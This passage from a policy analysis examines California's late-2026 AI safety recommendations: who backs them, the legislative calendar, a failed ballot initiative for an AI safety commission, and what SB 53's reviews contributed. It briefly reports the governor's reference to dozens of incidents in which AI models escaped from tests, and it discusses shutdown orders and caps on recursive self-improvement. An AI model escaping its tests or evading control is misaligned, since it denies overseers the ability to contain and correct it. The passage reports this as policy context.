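CalMatters' account of the November recommendations does not mention the Department of Technology's review. The governor's announcement credits the Government Operations Agency, the four experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The Department is part of the Government Operations Agency, so the agency advised on one of the three definitions about six weeks before its own department was required to do so.

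This makes legislators less likely to treat the Department's first report as an independent view. If the Department endorses the investment test, legislators will hear the same advice twice from the same part of government. If it recommends keeping only the revenue test, opponents of the plan will be able to cite one state body against another.

### Supporters, developers and critics

The governor's office published a collection of favourable reactions the day after the report's release, but these don't indicate how much opposition the bills will meet. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, praised the proposals for embedded evaluators, emergency orders and minimum standards. AVERI wanted Newsom to call a special session of the legislature or use his existing powers. It also wanted verifiers' first priority to be monitoring progress towards recursive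 self-improvement.

Several of these supporters were already committed to outside auditing. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which had sponsored SB 813, the bill that set up the framework for independent verification organisations, called the report a "full-throated endorsement" of them. He also congratulated Hadfield, who had argued for years that governments should license private regulators of AI. Their expertise may explain why this part of the plan is so detailed, but their approval is not evidence that enough competent verifiers exist.

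Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the report "excellent". He had expected little from the kill switch and was pleasantly surprised by the advice on how shutdown powers should work. He was more cautious about incident reporting, because much depends on the exact wording of a bill. He also joked that the state was banning recursive self-improvement, though the proposal would only allow a cap later.

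A campaign for immediate limits criticises this point. AI Special Session's *Newsom* quotes the agency's statement, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately", and argues that clear evidence of danger may arrive too late to act on. The disagreement is partly about which mistake is worse. An early cap might stop harmless uses of AI in research and push the work to other states, while a late one might come after a developer had lost control. Waiting also depends on officials recognising when a cap is needed, and companies could press them heavily to delay.

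Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged that the report advanced discussion of issues like independent evaluation. Cuéllar had co-led the working group whose 2025 report shaped SB 53. In the remarks CalMatters quotes, he did not endorse shutdown orders or limits on AI-led development. Anthropic and OpenAI had both said in September that they would commit to third-party monitoring, so a law requiring it would burden them less than it would a competitor that had made no such promise.

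That is a change from 2024, when several of the largest developers fiercely opposed SB 1047. Opposition could still be strong, since business groups resisted SB 53, which mainly required disclosure, and the new plan adds state standards and the power to stop a product. Companies might reasonably object that a state office has little experience of testing frontier models, or that a national rule would be better. Newsom has invited Congress to adopt his plan or treat it as a minimum that states may exceed, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). President Trump has called the demands for a slowdown in AI a "conspiracy", so his administration is unlikely to support either option.

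### The legislature's calendar

The November recommendations are not binding, and legislators can ignore them just as they can ignore the Department of Technology's yearly advice. Unlike that advice, the recommendations came at Newsom's request, and he has campaigned for them and wanted a law before he left office.

On 23 November, near the end of his term, Newsom said that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) reports that he otherwise expected his successor to finish the job "five, six months later".

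The old legislature's session ended on 30 November, and its unfinished bills lapsed. Chris Micheli, an expert on California's legislature, says in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) that the new legislature meets on 7 December for about two hours, then recesses until 4 January, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Micheli thinks a December special session is unlikely and expects the new governor and legislature to take up AI in January.

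Members can introduce bills on 7 December. But in a regular session, California's constitution bars committees from hearing most bills until the 31st day after introduction, unless three quarters of the chamber agree to waive the wait. A bill introduced that day therefore could not normally get a hearing before 7 January. This rule does not apply in a special session.

A special session would also bring new rules into force sooner, though perhaps not as soon as Newsom hopes. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reports that a special session would let the legislation take effect immediately. Under the state constitution, this is true only of urgency bills, which need a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Other bills take effect on the 91st day after the special session ends. If a session ended on 28 February 2027, its laws would apply from 30 May, seven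 months earlier than a regular-session bill that took effect the following January.

Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers, whom he did not name, had drafted bills based on the recommendations. Wolffe mentions McNerney, who has proposed safety standards and compulsory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker, who has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development. Becker announced his bill on 20 October, four weeks before the report came out, so it is very unlikely to have originated with the report.

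Newsom also plans to issue another executive order in the week of 7 December so that agencies can start preparing to carry out the proposed laws before they pass. Agencies could, for example, plan staffing or draft application forms for verifiers, but only a statute can give them the power to order a developer to shut down a model.

The outcome now depends mostly on Xavier Becerra. He called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. In *Artificial Intelligence*, his campaign had promised "firm guardrails" through a process that includes industry input "but is not captured by it". That wording leaves him room to soften the plan. Wiener will not be in the state Senate to defend it, because voters have elected him to Congress, where he has promised to introduce AI safety legislation.

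### The ballot measure for an AI safety commission

A more ambitious proposal, meant to bypass the legislature, had appeared before the incidents. The official summary of 4 February, the Attorney General of California's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), describes an initiative to create a California AI Safety Commission with seven expert members. Companies that met the initiative's criteria would have to submit safety plans covering job losses as well as loss of human control, and notify the commission before expanding their systems' capabilities. The Legislative Analyst's Office had reviewed the proposal in *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) in January, the month SB 53 took effect.

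Supporters needed about 547,000 valid signatures to put an initiative like this on the 2026 ballot. They had 180 days from the official summary to collect them, a period that would have ended in early August. The measure has evidently not become law, since CalMatters' November account of California's AI rules mentions no such commission and both governors were still treating independent oversight as something for legislators to create.

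The initiative's failure to become law by then is weak evidence that a detailed proposal needs public alarm to succeed, since initiatives also fail for lack of money. Even if an initiative passes, California's legislature cannot amend it without voter approval unless the initiative allows it, so a compute threshold in such a law could become harder to change than the one in SB 53.

### Whether SB 53's reviews played a part

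The timing strongly suggests that the reviews did not start this attempt to strengthen the rules. Newsom issued his order more than three months before the first reports were due, and the comment period for the Department of Technology's review closed before the July attack on Hugging Face. Even if SB 53 had contained no review provisions, the incidents, the order, the expert panel and the new bills could all have followed in much the same way.

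Newsom's political ambitions may explain more about the plan's origins. CalMatters calls him a likely presidential contender in 2028, and the plan let him contrast California with the Trump administration. His ambitions don't make the recommendations wrong, but another governor might have waited after the same incidents. Becerra's support suggests that the plan no longer depends on Newsom's career.

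The argument that SB 53 as a whole was irrelevant is much weaker. The law already provided a legal definition of catastrophic risk, a set of documents for verifiers to check and an office to receive incident reports. The agencies' plan would shorten an existing deadline and extend existing whistleblower protections. Having these provisions to build on probably helped the agencies finish in 59 days. Without SB 53, legislators could still have borrowed most of the same ideas from SB 1047, but they would have had to reopen old arguments about which companies to cover.

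Evidence gathered under SB 53 might also have reached the agencies without a yearly report. The Office of Emergency Services has been able to receive developers' incident reports since January 2026, and SB 53 lets it share them with other state agencies. The office later advised the Government Operations Agency on the November recommendations. Confidential reports could have influenced those recommendations, but there is no public evidence that they did. The governor's announcement relies on "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped from tests, and the best-known of these were already public.

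The yearly reports may become more influential. The first are due three days before Becerra takes office, and he has promised to "calibrate further where the evidence says we need to". If public interest fades during 2027, a legislator could use the January 2028 reports to raise the subject again.

The first incident summary could also work against the plan. If it reports no critical safety incidents in 2026, an opponent could cite it as official evidence that California does not need emergency powers. Only legislators who knew how narrowly SB 53 defines an incident would be likely to see the flaw in that argument.

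Stronger rules would make later summaries more informative and, for a while, harder to compare. If a wider definition took effect on 1 January 2028, the summary due a year later would be the first to cover a full year under it. The incident count could rise sharply even if models had become safer, so legislators would need the office to show how many incidents the old definition would also have covered.
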